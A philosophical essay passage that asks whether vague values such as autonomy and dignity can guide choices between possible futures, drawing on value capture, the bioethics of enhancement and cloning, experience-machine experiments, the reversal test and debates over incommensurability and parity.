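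Nguyen takes the story from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied online discussions among prospective students. Most of the students came to treat the highest-ranked school that would accept them as the best one for them. Most schools with unusual missions abandoned those missions, because a school that dropped in the ranking lost donations and applicants. The schools may only have been responding to pressure, and so may some of the students, since employers read the rankings too. But Nguyen thinks that many students had stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and had adopted the magazine's answer. He calls this value capture, which happens when a person or group adopts a value from outside, usually a simplified one, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances.

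Everyone gets values from other people, and he doesn't object to that, but he thinks a value needs adjusting to the person who holds it. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He began to enjoy himself when he looked for elegant climbs instead and tried to do them gracefully. An official measure doesn't allow such adjustments, because it has to mean the same thing to everyone who uses it. England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, and only local people could judge its size. A distant government can administer acres much more easily, but an acre may be too barren to feed anyone.

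This is also Nguyen's answer to people who say we only need better metrics. A metric is useful to a large institution because it leaves out whatever varies from place to place, and some of what it leaves out will matter to somebody. Warnings about a metric's limits may not help much either. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining how crude the ranking was. Governments largely ignored the report and competed to rise in the ranking. A government could treat a flourishing score the same way. If the officials who built B started with satisfaction because it was the easiest part of a good life to measure, they may have forgotten by the end that they had wanted to measure the other parts too.

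Defenders of metrics can reply that people often choose them for good reasons. The game designer Jane McGonigal argues that points and levels make dull tasks enjoyable, so they can help someone who already wants to exercise or learn a language. Nguyen accepts that they can help, and he doesn't count this as value capture if the person stays in charge. For example, someone might aim for a daily number of steps for a few months, then ask whether she feels better, and stop if she doesn't. He also accepts that governments need clear shared targets to vaccinate a population or cut carbon emissions, and that these targets can be worth using despite what they leave out.

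Staying in charge may be difficult, since people can forget why they started counting, but they can also notice that something has gone wrong. 99% Invisible's *The Score* tells how Nguyen himself spent years trying to publish in highly ranked philosophy journals, until he was so bored with his work that he nearly left the profession. He gave up on the rankings and went back to the questions that made him curious, a choice he could not have based on the rankings.

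A metric can also protect people from those who misuse a vague word. If the authorities in B announce that their people enjoy "true autonomy", a citizen who disagrees may struggle to prove them wrong. If they have to publish how many people refused an assigned job last year and what happened to them, she has specific evidence to use in her argument. The authorities may learn to manipulate the figures by assigning a few dreadful jobs that everyone is allowed to refuse. She would then have to explain why those refusals shouldn't count, but she would still be in a better position than if she had no figures.

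## Whether judgements about familiar cases carry over to unfamiliar futures

Figures on refused jobs would help a citizen of B because refusing a job there would be much like refusing one here. The critic may accept this but doubt that learning words such as "autonomy" and "dignity" from the lives around them prepares people to judge stranger futures, such as a world of redesigned bodies or simulated lives. Johnson had the same worry about words used far from their usual setting, and Bridgman had it about concepts applied beyond the range of any instrument.

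People might be unable to tell whether a strange world contains the value, or they might see clearly that it doesn't and dislike the world only because it is strange. Both possibilities come up in the dispute over human enhancement, the use of technology to make people healthier, cleverer or longer-lived than anyone is naturally.

### Fukuyama and Factor X

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that the most serious danger of biotechnology is that it may change human nature. He thinks that if we ignore everything that varies between people, such as looks, talent and wealth, something remains that entitles everyone to the same basic respect. He calls this Factor X, and thinks it consists of qualities such as reason and language all coming together in a human being, rather than any one of them alone.

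Fukuyama has a good reason to worry about something he can't specify. In *Sorry Our Souls Just Died* (2002), an extract from the book, he points out that obvious dangers are the easiest to deal with, and that governments regulated nuclear technology strictly from the start. Biotechnology is more likely to offer a "devil's bargain", such as freedom from depression in exchange for creativity. He also warns that each small step may look reasonable, so that people don't notice what they are giving up. People who have lost a capacity may be unable to miss it. If we don't understand what a capacity does, we have more reason not to remove it.

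This supports caution, but we can't tell from it which changes to be cautious about. "Factor X" has some meaning, because everyone now alive has it and a brick doesn't. But everyone who has it also has human genes, human emotions and a human lifespan, so the examples can't show which of these matter. If parents altered their daughter's genes so that she would live to 200, and she was otherwise an ordinary girl, nobody could tell from the examples whether she had Factor X. Fukuyama would allow therapy and discourage "human redesign", but vaccines give people a resistance that nobody is born with, and hardly anyone thinks vaccinated people lose their dignity.

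Autonomy is easier to extend to new cases because, in ordinary life, people sometimes have it without other good things. The plumber with the struggling business, for example, had autonomy but little comfort. People who can distinguish the two in his life have some idea what to look for in B.

### Kass on repugnance

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe. Leon Kass, a physician who taught at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998) that the United States should ban human cloning before anyone tried it. Most people found the idea of cloning a person revolting, though many couldn't say why, and Kass thought they should trust the feeling. He wrote that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a "deep wisdom" that people can't fully explain through reasoning.

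Kass admits that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them. But he asks whether anyone can fully explain what is wrong with incest between a father and daughter who both consent. The genetic risks of inbreeding don't seem to be the whole explanation, because few of us would feel any better about the incest if the father were sterile. We are surer that incest is wrong than we are of any explanation, and Kass thinks we should be suspicious of anyone who tries to explain our horror away.

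He is right about incest, and the speaker relies on something similar whenever she judges a case without a definition. But people have seen for thousands of years what incest does to families. Nobody has met a human clone, so our revulsion at cloning can't draw on any experience of how clones live.

Kass says that people recoil from cloning because they sense a violation, not because cloning is strange or new. But people are often wrong about what causes their feelings. They have also felt widespread repugnance at harmless things. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. Kass puts the burden of argument on anyone who wants to dismiss a widespread repugnance, so by his rule interracial couples in 1958 would have had to justify their marriages.

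In vitro fertilisation is a closer parallel to cloning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recalls, in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), that people in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage to children who learned that they had started life in a test tube. The prediction was false. Kass thinks that getting used to such techniques has made the public more willing to accept cloning. When people stop shuddering at something, they may have lost a useful warning or discovered that the warning was mistaken. We can find out which happened with in vitro fertilisation because the children have grown up.

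Kass partly explains his revulsion. A cloned child would have genes that somebody else had already lived with, and her parents might always compare her with the original. They would also have chosen what she was like instead of accepting her as a surprise. Researchers can investigate these fears about her independence, for example by studying children whose parents had them to replace a dead brother or sister. Repugnance may have led Kass to these reasons, but people who don't share it can still assess them.

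### Whether dignity is a useless concept

Fukuyama and Kass both fear for human dignity. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the *British Medical Journal* that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics. She thought people who appeal to it either mean something clearer, such as respect for autonomy, or are repeating a slogan. Supporters of euthanasia, for example, say a patient who dies slowly and in great pain loses her dignity, while opponents say a doctor who ended her life would violate it. Many readers objected to the article, including one who said he couldn't define dignity but knew it when he saw it.

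People recognise many violations of dignity. *A human right to assisted dying* describes a list by a writer named Mann that includes rape, a slap in the face and a doctor who won't look a patient in the eye. It also includes clapping at the wrong moment in a concert, which many people would just call embarrassing. So "dignity" has clear cases and borderline ones, as "bald" does. The word doesn't seem to be just another name for autonomy. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* argues that if it were, a person who freely agreed to become a slave would lose no dignity, which only some libertarians would accept.

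Suzy Killmister's *Dignity* (2010) answers Macklin by defining the term. Killmister starts from four meanings that the philosopher Doris Schroeder had distinguished: the worth of every rational being, conduct that befits a person's rank, ordinary decorum, and the sort of virtue that Nelson Mandela showed in prison. She sets rank aside as outdated, looks for what connects the other three, and concludes that dignity is "the inherent capacity for upholding one's principles".

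A capacity, in Killmister's sense, is a potential that a person may be temporarily unable to use. An injured runner can't race today, but she keeps the capacity to race. Similarly, hospital staff who leave a patient half-naked on a trolley prevent her from living by her standards of decency, but she keeps the capacity to do so. Killmister can therefore explain how everyone can have a dignity that nobody can take away, and how a hospital can still violate it.

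Killmister's definition also implies that two patients with the same autonomy can differ in dignity. Suppose they have the same examination and equally little control over it, but only one has a screen around her bed. The patient in full view may be unable to maintain her standards. The definition also has some uncomfortable results. It implies that a racist patient who feels humiliated by having a black doctor suffers a loss of dignity, though Killmister thinks the hospital should refuse to change the doctor, because equality and the doctor's dignity also matter. And people who never have been and never will be self-conscious have no dignity on her account. *Dignity as recognition respect* proposes a broader account that covers seriously ill infants.

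Killmister shows that the concept of dignity can be useful in a hospital, but her definition gives odder results in unfamiliar societies. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state breeds people for particular jobs, conditions them to like their position and gives them a drug for unhappy moments. Most citizens easily live up to their standards, such as being promiscuous and always buying new things, so by Killmister's definition their dignity seems intact. If the state has bred the capacity for principles out of the lowest caste, then by the same definition members of that caste have no dignity to violate. Yet most readers think that something has gone badly wrong with the dignity of everyone in the novel.

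The same could happen with B. If its people grow up believing that a decent person follows her advisers' decisions, they uphold their principles every day. A definition that fits all the familiar cases may still give the wrong answer in an unfamiliar one, so even with the definition he asked for, the critic couldn't be confident about strange futures.

### Bostrom on posthuman dignity

Bostrom and Kass disagree about human enhancement, but they agree that the citizens in Huxley's *Brave New World* lack dignity. Kass thinks that people who gain full technical control over human nature will inevitably end up like them. Bostrom, who thinks people should be free to enhance themselves, answers that these citizens aren't enhanced, because the state has deliberately stunted their minds and emotions and taught them not to want independence.

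Bostrom separates dignity as moral status, which entitles a person to basic respect, from dignity as a kind of worthiness or nobility. He thinks that "posthumans", people with far greater abilities or much longer lives than ours, could have both. Fukuyama fears that ordinary people would lose their equal status if posthumans arrived. Bostrom replies that Western societies have already extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property. He adds that a hunter-gatherer might think we were already posthuman, since we live in cities, talk to people far away and live about three times as long as people did in the Stone Age, yet few of us think we have lost our dignity.

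Bostrom's 2005 paper gives only a dictionary entry for dignity in the sense of worthiness, yet he and Kass both apply the concept easily to Huxley's citizens. They can agree about a society that never existed because Huxley made it out of things his readers knew, such as propaganda, drugs and servility.

People are less likely to agree about a society with fewer familiar parts. Bostrom's posthumans might be able to control their own emotions, so a widow could switch off her grief on the way home from the funeral. Some people would admire her self-command, and others would think her less dignified than a widow who wept. In *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008), Bostrom treats dignity as an excellence that comes in degrees, so the widow might have more or less of it than we do. He argues convincingly that posthumans *could* have dignity, but we can't use his argument to find out whether she does.

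### Nozick's experience machine

The speaker may recognise that B lacks autonomy and still be wrong to mind. Perhaps she dislikes B only because she isn't used to it. Philosophers have tested a similar suspicion with the experience machine, a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. The machine stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be making a friend or writing a great novel while she floats in a tank. She chooses her experiences in advance and then forgets that she is in the machine. Other people can use machines too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

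Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine for life. He was arguing against hedonism, here meaning the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. If people turn down a more pleasant life, the best explanation may be that something besides pleasure matters. The speaker's case against B is similar, since B also offers more satisfaction but she thinks it lacks something. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers treated Nozick's argument for decades as a decisive objection to hedonism.

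In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported what happens when the offer is reversed. He told undergraduates to imagine that their whole lives so far had taken place inside an experience machine, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. Different groups of 24 students learned different things about the lives waiting for them outside. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results:

| Life outside the machine | Wanted to unplug |
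|---|---|
| No information | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Most people should have left, whatever was waiting outside, if they cared above all about reality, and life in Monaco should have tempted nearly everyone if they cared only about pleasure. Yet half of the people offered Monaco stayed. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference of this kind status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

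The groups were small, and with 24 people, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Researchers have since confirmed status quo bias in more ordinary choices. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans, that repeated four decision problems from a 1988 study, including one about dividing a budget. Support for the bias was strong in three of the four.

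But a person can prefer her present life without being biased. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that anyone who left De Brigard's machine would lose her friends and her home. Someone who turns down a better job abroad because her friends live here isn't irrational. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), the philosopher Dan Weijers accepts that such attachments could explain De Brigard's results as well as status quo bias does. He thinks the explanation may depend on whether people want their friends to be real or only want to keep experiencing their company.

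### Changing the offer

In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Weijers reports larger experiments of his own, in which he gave several versions of the story to first-year marketing and philosophy students. In Nozick's version, 66 of 79 chose reality, but about a third of those 66 gave reasons that broke the rules of the story, such as a fear that the machine wouldn't work properly. Others said they had responsibilities to other people.

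Weijers then wrote a version meant to remove these distractions. In it, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. When Weijers asked what would be best for Boris himself, about 55% of 77 students chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's version.

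Familiarity may account for only part of this change. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributes 16 percentage points to removing irrelevant worries, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to removing the advantage a life has from being the current one. The last figure is uncertain. In a first round in 2011, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger, Boris, when he had already spent half his life in it, and 45 of 93 chose it when he hadn't. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the same change seems to have had little effect in the later round.

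Boris's life in the machine was also much more enjoyable, so a student who valued reality might still have decided that pleasure outweighed that value. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested this by making Boris equally happy in either life. Of 81 online participants, 73 said that he should choose reality. They can't just have been favouring what he was used to, because he had still spent half his life in the machine and half in reality.

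The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, which makes the missing option less of a problem. A more serious objection is that even a person who is 99% sure that reality is worthless should choose it if they give up nothing by doing so, just as someone who doubts that a lottery ticket will win should still accept it as a gift. So Rowland's result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but not that they would give up much happiness for it.

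The speaker has a similar difficulty. She can say that B is worse than A in one respect, which is like the choice Rowland offered, or that B is worse overall despite its greater satisfaction, which is like the choice Weijers offered. The experiments suggest that people's reactions to the first claim are steadier.

Whether people say they would enter Nozick's experience machine depends on details he left out. In 2018 Weijers reported that 42% of 140 Americans would accept a place in an improved version of the machine. When he told another 101 that their families and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% would accept. Many people who seemed to prefer reality may have wanted to stay with their families and friends. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), Löhr tested whether trained philosophers judge such stories better than other people do, and found them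 only slightly more consistent and about as likely to ignore the rules of the story.

In a 2021 study, Inglis asked people at a Chinese university to imagine a future in which every sentient being is wired to a machine that gives constant pure pleasure and no other experience. Only 5.3% thought this would be a good future that we should want to bring about. The rest may have seen that it lacks nearly everything they value. They may also have pictured it as boring, which it couldn't be for anyone in it, or found it disgusting because it reminded them of heroin.

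### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise average human intelligence. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether it would be good to lower it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is better than any nearby level. She might be right. Doctors think it bad to raise or lower a healthy person's temperature, and they can explain why 37°C suits the body. But it would be a coincidence if, out of all possible levels of intelligence, we had the best one. If she can't explain why we do, we have reason to suspect that she prefers the present level only because it is familiar.

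A friend of Kass had already put a similar case to him, asking whether he would defend asexual reproduction as natural if humans had always reproduced that way and somebody now invented sex. Kass answered that human life could never have arisen without sex, because only sexual animals look for others to complete them, and human love and sociability grew out of that search. This is a reason to value sex, but it doesn't answer the friend's question. It also counts for little against cloning, because a cloned child would grow up to fall in love like anyone else.

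To apply the test to A and B, suppose that people make 70% of the important decisions about their own lives in our society, about the same in A, and 20% in B. The speaker thinks a fall from 70% to 20% would be bad, so we ask her about a rise to 95%. People would then choose their own medicines without prescriptions and decide for themselves whether a bridge was safe. If she welcomes this, she isn't just defending the present level. If she thinks it would be bad, she has to explain why 70% is about right. She might say that a person who had to inspect every bridge would have less time for the decisions she cares about. That explanation is sensible, but it doesn't justify B, where other people make the decisions she cares about most.

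Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. In their example, a pollutant is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment can raise it by the same amount. Most of us would use the treatment. Years later the pollutant disappears, so people will become cleverer unless somebody reverses the treatment. Anyone who wouldn't reverse it has a reason to think that higher intelligence would have been good all along.

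The speaker can use a similar story to make B the familiar future. Suppose an illness makes every decision agonising, and people let advisers decide for them until it passes 30 years later. By then everyone is used to the advisers, and people would be somewhat more satisfied keeping them. If the speaker still thinks people should take their decisions back, she can't be favouring the arrangement that is familiar within the story. She is only imagining being used to B, but people do sometimes reject restrictions they have lived with for years. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939, and the government abolished them in 1952 after a motorist refused to show his and fought the case in court.

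Passing these tests gives the speaker an answer to the critic who says she objects to B only because it is new. It doesn't prove that A is better, because she might be biased in some other way.

### Recognising a loss and minding it

The participants in De Brigard's, Weijers's and Rowland's experiments knew from the stories which life was real. They disagreed about how much that mattered, and their answers changed with the details. The critic can fairly conclude that a person's first reaction to a strange future is weak evidence that the future would be worse. But the results don't show that "reality" is meaningless, because people can understand a distinction and still be unsure how much it matters.

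In the story Weijers used in 2011, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, but in the later round they only seemed to. About 60% of students chose the machine for Boris in the first round and 55% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some students may have missed the change, since it was a small part of a long story in which the machine also offered a great deal of pleasure. But if they noticed it, the loss of autonomy had little effect on their choice, which should worry the speaker more than being unable to define the word.

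She has better evidence about B than anyone has about the tank. Other people already decide where conscripts, monks and long-term hospital patients live and what they do all day. She can ask them what they miss, whether they stopped missing it, and whether they think that was a gain. She has nobody to ask about a world in which people share their memories and moods, and she may not even be able to tell whether anything is missing from it.

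## Whether a value with gaps can guide choice

Choosing between futures can be hard even when neither is strange. Suppose people understand A and C as well as anyone could and have to vote for one. C has more satisfaction and A has more autonomy, and neither is determinately better because the ranking depends on how much weight satisfaction gets. In practical terms, the critic's objection is that the speaker has urged people to care about autonomy but can't tell them which of the two to build.

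How much it should trouble her depends on why she has no answer. One of the futures may be better, but she can't find out which. "Better" may be too vague to settle the matter, or the two futures may be related in some way other than "better", "worse" or "equally good".

### The small-improvement test

If A and C were equally good, the voters could toss a coin. In the 1980s the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for whether two things are equally good. If neither is better, and we could slightly improve one without making it better than the other, then they are not equally good. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, treat this test as the starting point of the modern debate.

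Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, applies the test to a holiday. Katie, who lives in Sweden, can take an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill or a cheaper one to the beaches of Florida. Neither seems better for her. If the trips were equally good, adding 5 kronor (about 50 euro cents) to the price of the Churchill trip would make Florida the better choice. But such a small increase wouldn't settle the matter, so the trips aren't equally good. A and C aren't equally good either, since a small gain in A's autonomy doesn't make the vote any easier.

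The test assumes that neither option is better. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) describes two ways that could be wrong. Katie may not know which holiday is better, or it may be neither true nor false that Churchill is better. In the second case, the test can't definitely rule out equality either. For example, A and C are equal if satisfaction gets exactly half the weight. Since that weight is admissible, it is indeterminate whether they are equal, just as it is indeterminate whether A is better.

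### Broome's argument that the gap is vagueness

Broome (1997) argues in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* that vagueness explains all the ordinary cases. We can imagine versions of C that differ only in how much autonomy people have. With the earlier scores, A is determinately better than any version that scores below about 1.3 for autonomy, and determinately worse than any that scores above about 5.1. The hard cases lie in between, and they include C itself, which scores 4. Raz would say that in these cases it is false that either future is better and false that they are equal, whereas Broome thinks it is neither true nor false that C is better.

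He asks what happens at the upper edge of Raz's zone. It is hard to believe that at some exact score C suddenly changes from definitely not better than A to definitely better. So there should be borderline versions of C near that edge. For each of these, it is false that A is better, but not false that C is. Broome then applies what he calls the collapsing principle:

Whenever "y is better than x" is false but "x is better than y" isn't false, x is the better of the two.

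By this principle, each supposedly borderline version of C is better than A, so it isn't borderline. The same argument works at the lower edge. Raz's zone must therefore have sharp edges, which Broome finds incredible because nobody could detect them. He concludes that there is no such zone and that the whole gap is vagueness. He admits that his own view also implies a sharp line, between versions for which "C is better" is true and versions for which it isn't, but he considers this the lesser problem.

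Broome supports the principle with an example from Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. Suppose the next suburb must be named after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one. The officials decide that it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye. Broome thinks they needn't hesitate to choose Exe, and that this could be so obvious only if Exe was greater. But it could also be obvious if Exe was either greater than Wye or just as great, because the officials could then safely choose him without knowing which.

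Carlson (2004) attacks the principle with a case of this kind in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that certainly counts, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. It is unsettled whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, though it certainly doesn't make anyone a worse one. So it is false that Beth is better, and not false that Alf is better. The principle implies that Alf is better, but he is better only if rhetorical skill counts, which is unsettled. Similar cases arise for autonomy, such as the future in which addiction has been cured, since it may be unclear whether freedom from cravings is part of autonomy.

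In *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, Constantinescu (2011) replies by restricting the principle to words whose criteria are settled. This deals with the case of Alf and Beth, but the principle would then no longer apply to "autonomy", and probably not to "better" either.

An example of Elson's has since persuaded Broome that the principle isn't always true. Elson likes to holiday in large countries, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is a better destination than Ireland, which is true only if France is large. But it also implies that China is a better destination than France, which is true only if France isn't large. Broome thinks the example is contrived and that the principle may still hold in common cases.

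None of these examples shows that Raz's kind of gap exists. Alf, for instance, is either better than Beth or just as good. Rabinowicz therefore looks for a case in which it is unclear whether one option is better than another or is neither better, worse nor equal. Many people think that adding a person with a fairly good life makes the world neither better nor worse, although adding an extremely happy person might make it better. The worlds with and without the fairly happy person can't be equally good, because if she were slightly happier, adding her would still seem to make the world neither better nor worse. If the line between fairly good and extremely happy lives is vague, for some lives it is unclear whether adding them improves the world, but clear that it doesn't make the world worse. Anyone who accepts this description has to reject the collapsing principle. Broome can reply that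 the description assumes the kind of gap he is arguing against.

Elson defends the vagueness view without the principle. We already need vagueness to explain words like "bald", and a vague exchange rate between price and excitement is enough to explain Katie's difficulty. So anyone who believes in a further kind of gap has to show why we need it. This is a good reason to try vagueness first, though it doesn't prove that vagueness explains everything.

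### Parity and permissible preferences

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, thinks we do need a fourth relation beside better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". A career in investment banking and one in interior design may be too different for any of the usual three relations to hold, and yet be broadly similar in value. She thinks we expect only three relations because lengths and weights have only three.

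One of Chang's arguments is that we can settle a vague question by choosing an answer. If the actor Jason Statham is a borderline case of baldness, we can simply decide to call him bald, but deciding to call banking the better career doesn't settle whether it is. Constantinescu suggests that the difference comes from how much the answer matters. Hardly anyone cared whether Jaffa Cakes were cakes or biscuits until 1991, when British customs officials challenged their classification as cakes. Britain taxed chocolate-covered biscuits but not cakes, so the parties had to argue the question in court, and the answer no longer seemed arbitrary. Chang replies that the difference remains even when nothing is at stake. A teacher who can't tell which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful doesn't find out by declaring one the winner.

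She is right about the teacher, but parity isn't the only explanation. The speaker's range of weights was partly a moral claim. If the speaker decreed that satisfaction gets 60% of the weight, her critic could still ask whether it deserves that much, because she can't settle a moral question by decree, whether or not parity exists.

Rabinowicz's model allows for both parity and vagueness. He defines value relations by the preferences people may have. One thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and the two are equally good if everyone ought to be indifferent between them. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. Vagueness arises when it is unclear which preferences are permissible.

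Suppose, for example, that people may clearly give satisfaction any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, but it is unclear whether they may go as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. A and C are then definitely on a par, because a person may use 0.4 and prefer A, or use 0.6 and prefer C. If A's autonomy rises from 6 to 7.7, A is ahead of C at every weight up to about 0.65. The improved A is then better than C if nobody may go above 0.6, but on a par with C if people may go up to 0.7, so it is indeterminate which relation holds. The example shows that the two kinds of gap are compatible, but a philosopher who thinks that only one weight is permissible will deny that it involves parity.

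These views lead to different advice about A and C. If one future is better and nobody knows which, the voters should look for more evidence and then treat the vote as a gamble. On Broome's view, neither choice is definitely permissible or definitely wrong. In Rabinowicz's model, each voter may prefer either future. Chang thinks the voters may create a new reason to choose one future by committing themselves to something it offers, such as the freedom in A. They may also "drift" into A, choosing it for the reasons that already favored it, without committing themselves. The voters have no reason to choose B on any of these views, because A is better than B at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7.

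### Deciding without a best option

*Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) surveys proposals for how to act when it is indeterminate what one ought to do. In one example, a person at a party said something that may have been a promise to vote for Mary as party president, and then learned that Fred's policies are much better. He remembers exactly what he said, but his words were ambiguous and he was neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk, so more facts about what happened wouldn't settle whether he promised.

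A voter could treat the question like any other uncertainty. If he thought all weights from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely, he would use the average of 0.5, at which A and C tie. But then the smallest improvement to A would decide his vote. Williams reports the same objection about a choice between an arts charity and a homeless charity, where giving an extra penny to one of them doesn't make the choice any easier.

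Another rule permits any option that isn't definitely wrong. Under this rule, the voters could choose A or C. But suppose a woman has promised to bring a bower bird something blue, and she has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. Bringing the fork isn't definitely wrong, so the rule permits it, although she should obviously bring the spoon.

If truth comes in degrees, she could choose whatever is permissible to the highest degree, which would be the spoon. Williams considers this the most promising of the proposals that revise the usual theory of truth. To apply it to A and C, the voters need a way to measure the degrees, and they might use the share of admissible weights at which each future is better. If w runs evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, each is better on half the range. But the voters could just as well use the ratio of satisfaction's weight to autonomy's. The ratio runs from about 0.43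 to 2.33, and A is better only when it is below 1, which is 30% of that range. They would then choose C, although neither the futures nor the limits on the weights have changed.

The rule also excludes sensible compromises. Suppose the voters could choose a future D that scores 8 for satisfaction and 4.9 for autonomy. D isn't the best of the three at any weight, so the rule never selects it. But D is never more than 0.47 points behind the best, whereas A and C can each be 0.8 points behind, so a cautious voter might reasonably prefer D. Williams notes that a similar rule for ordinary uncertainty, which tells people to do whatever is most likely to be right, is known to give wrong answers.

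Williams's own proposal also permits any option that isn't definitely wrong, but it requires more than picking one. The man from the party has to decide whether he promised, and resolve to treat similar remarks the same way in future. Anyone who blames him for voting for Mary has to assume that he didn't promise, and has no better grounds for this than he had for deciding that he did. He may still feel uneasy, because he could just as easily have decided the other way. Williams thinks that a good person avoids such arbitrary judgements when she can, which is why she brings the bower bird the spoon.

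Voters who chose A in this spirit would be resolving to give satisfaction less than half the weight from then on. If someone later proposed making people happier by choosing their careers for them, the voters would have to judge that proposal by the same weights.

### How two permissible choices can end badly

During the Second World War, one of Jean-Paul Sartre's students had to choose between looking after his mother in France and leaving for Britain to join the Free French Forces. Broome imagines that the student first turns down a fairly safe route to Britain. The next day that route has closed, and he takes a more dangerous one. Neither choice seems wrong by itself, but he ends up on the more dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one.

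The same can happen to the voters. Suppose they choose C over A. Ten years later they can switch to A−, which is like A except that its autonomy score is 5.8 instead of 6. Neither C nor A− is determinately better than the other, so they switch. They now have A−, which is worse than A at every admissible weight.

| w | A | C | A− | Choosing C over A | Choosing A− over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
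| 0.3 | 6.30 | 5.50 | 6.16 | wrong | right |
| 0.48 | 6.48 | 6.40 | 6.38 | wrong | wrong |
| 0.7 | 6.70 | 7.50 | 6.64 | right | wrong |

Choosing C over A is wrong if w is below 0.5, and choosing A− over C is wrong if w is above about 0.47. So at every weight, the voters made at least one wrong choice. Broome concludes that they definitely made a mistake, even if it is indeterminate which choice was wrong. He counts this in favour of vagueness. If the gap were of Raz's kind, both choices would be definitely permissible, and it would be hard to say what had gone wrong.

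Broome's argument, adapted to these futures, implies that voters who have chosen C need not refuse A−, although their earlier choice seems to require it. Suppose they had foolishly chosen B over A and were then offered A−. They should accept, because A− is better than B at every admissible weight, even though it is worse than the A they turned down. So people shouldn't always refuse an option because they once passed up a better version of it. Voters who come to regret choosing C may see A− as a way to undo most of the mistake.

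If they know about both votes in advance, they can avoid the problem by comparing whole plans. Any plan that ends in A− is worse than staying with A, so they can rule it out before the first vote. But people choosing a future will rarely know what options their grandchildren will have.

Chang doesn't think the voters need to have made a mistake. In her example, someone chooses interior design over banking, then switches to the banking job after it has lost its year-end bonus. Chang thinks people may do this and accept the loss. If one option were always at least as good as the others, she argues, we would only have to find out what to do and then do it. Hard choices let us decide for ourselves what kind of life to lead. The speaker may find this attractive, since she values autonomy.

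However, small losses can add up. From A−, the voters could move to a version of C with slightly less autonomy than the original, then to a version of A with even less, and so on. After ten rounds, the autonomy score of A would have fallen from 6 to 4, with no gain in satisfaction. Chang tries to limit such losses by allowing them only when the options are on a par. This rule wouldn't stop the voters, because the two futures in each vote would be about as hard to compare as A and C.

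Rabinowicz requires permissible preferences to be consistent. Nobody may prefer C to A, A to A− and A− to C at the same time, because those preferences form a cycle. But the voters may have changed their minds during the ten years, and Broome points out that people can do so rationally if they have reconsidered.

The resolution that Williams recommends would prevent the loss. Voters who chose C over A would have resolved to give satisfaction more than half the weight, and at those weights C is also better than A−. But after fifty years, most voters would not have made that resolution. Their grandparents could have written it into a constitution, but the speaker would be unlikely to welcome that, because it would take a decision away from the people who have to live with the result.

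### Whether a standard has to be usable

In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales answered a similar complaint about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. Opponents said that the theory must be wrong because nobody can work out all the consequences of an act before doing it. Bales replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. A correct account can still be of little use to someone who has to decide quickly. Similarly, a share is a good buy if its price is about to rise, but investors can't follow that as a rule, so they do better to spread their money over many companies.

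The speaker can use this distinction to defend the claim that B is worse for lacking autonomy, since the claim could be true even if nobody could use it to decide. But that doesn't answer the practical objection, which is only that autonomy can't guide a choice. The distinction also fits the utilitarian's problem better than the voters'. Someone who knew every consequence could apply the utilitarian standard, whereas the voters may know everything about A and C and still have no answer. And if a phrase such as "authentic vitality" is empty, it provides no standard, not even one that is true but hard to use.

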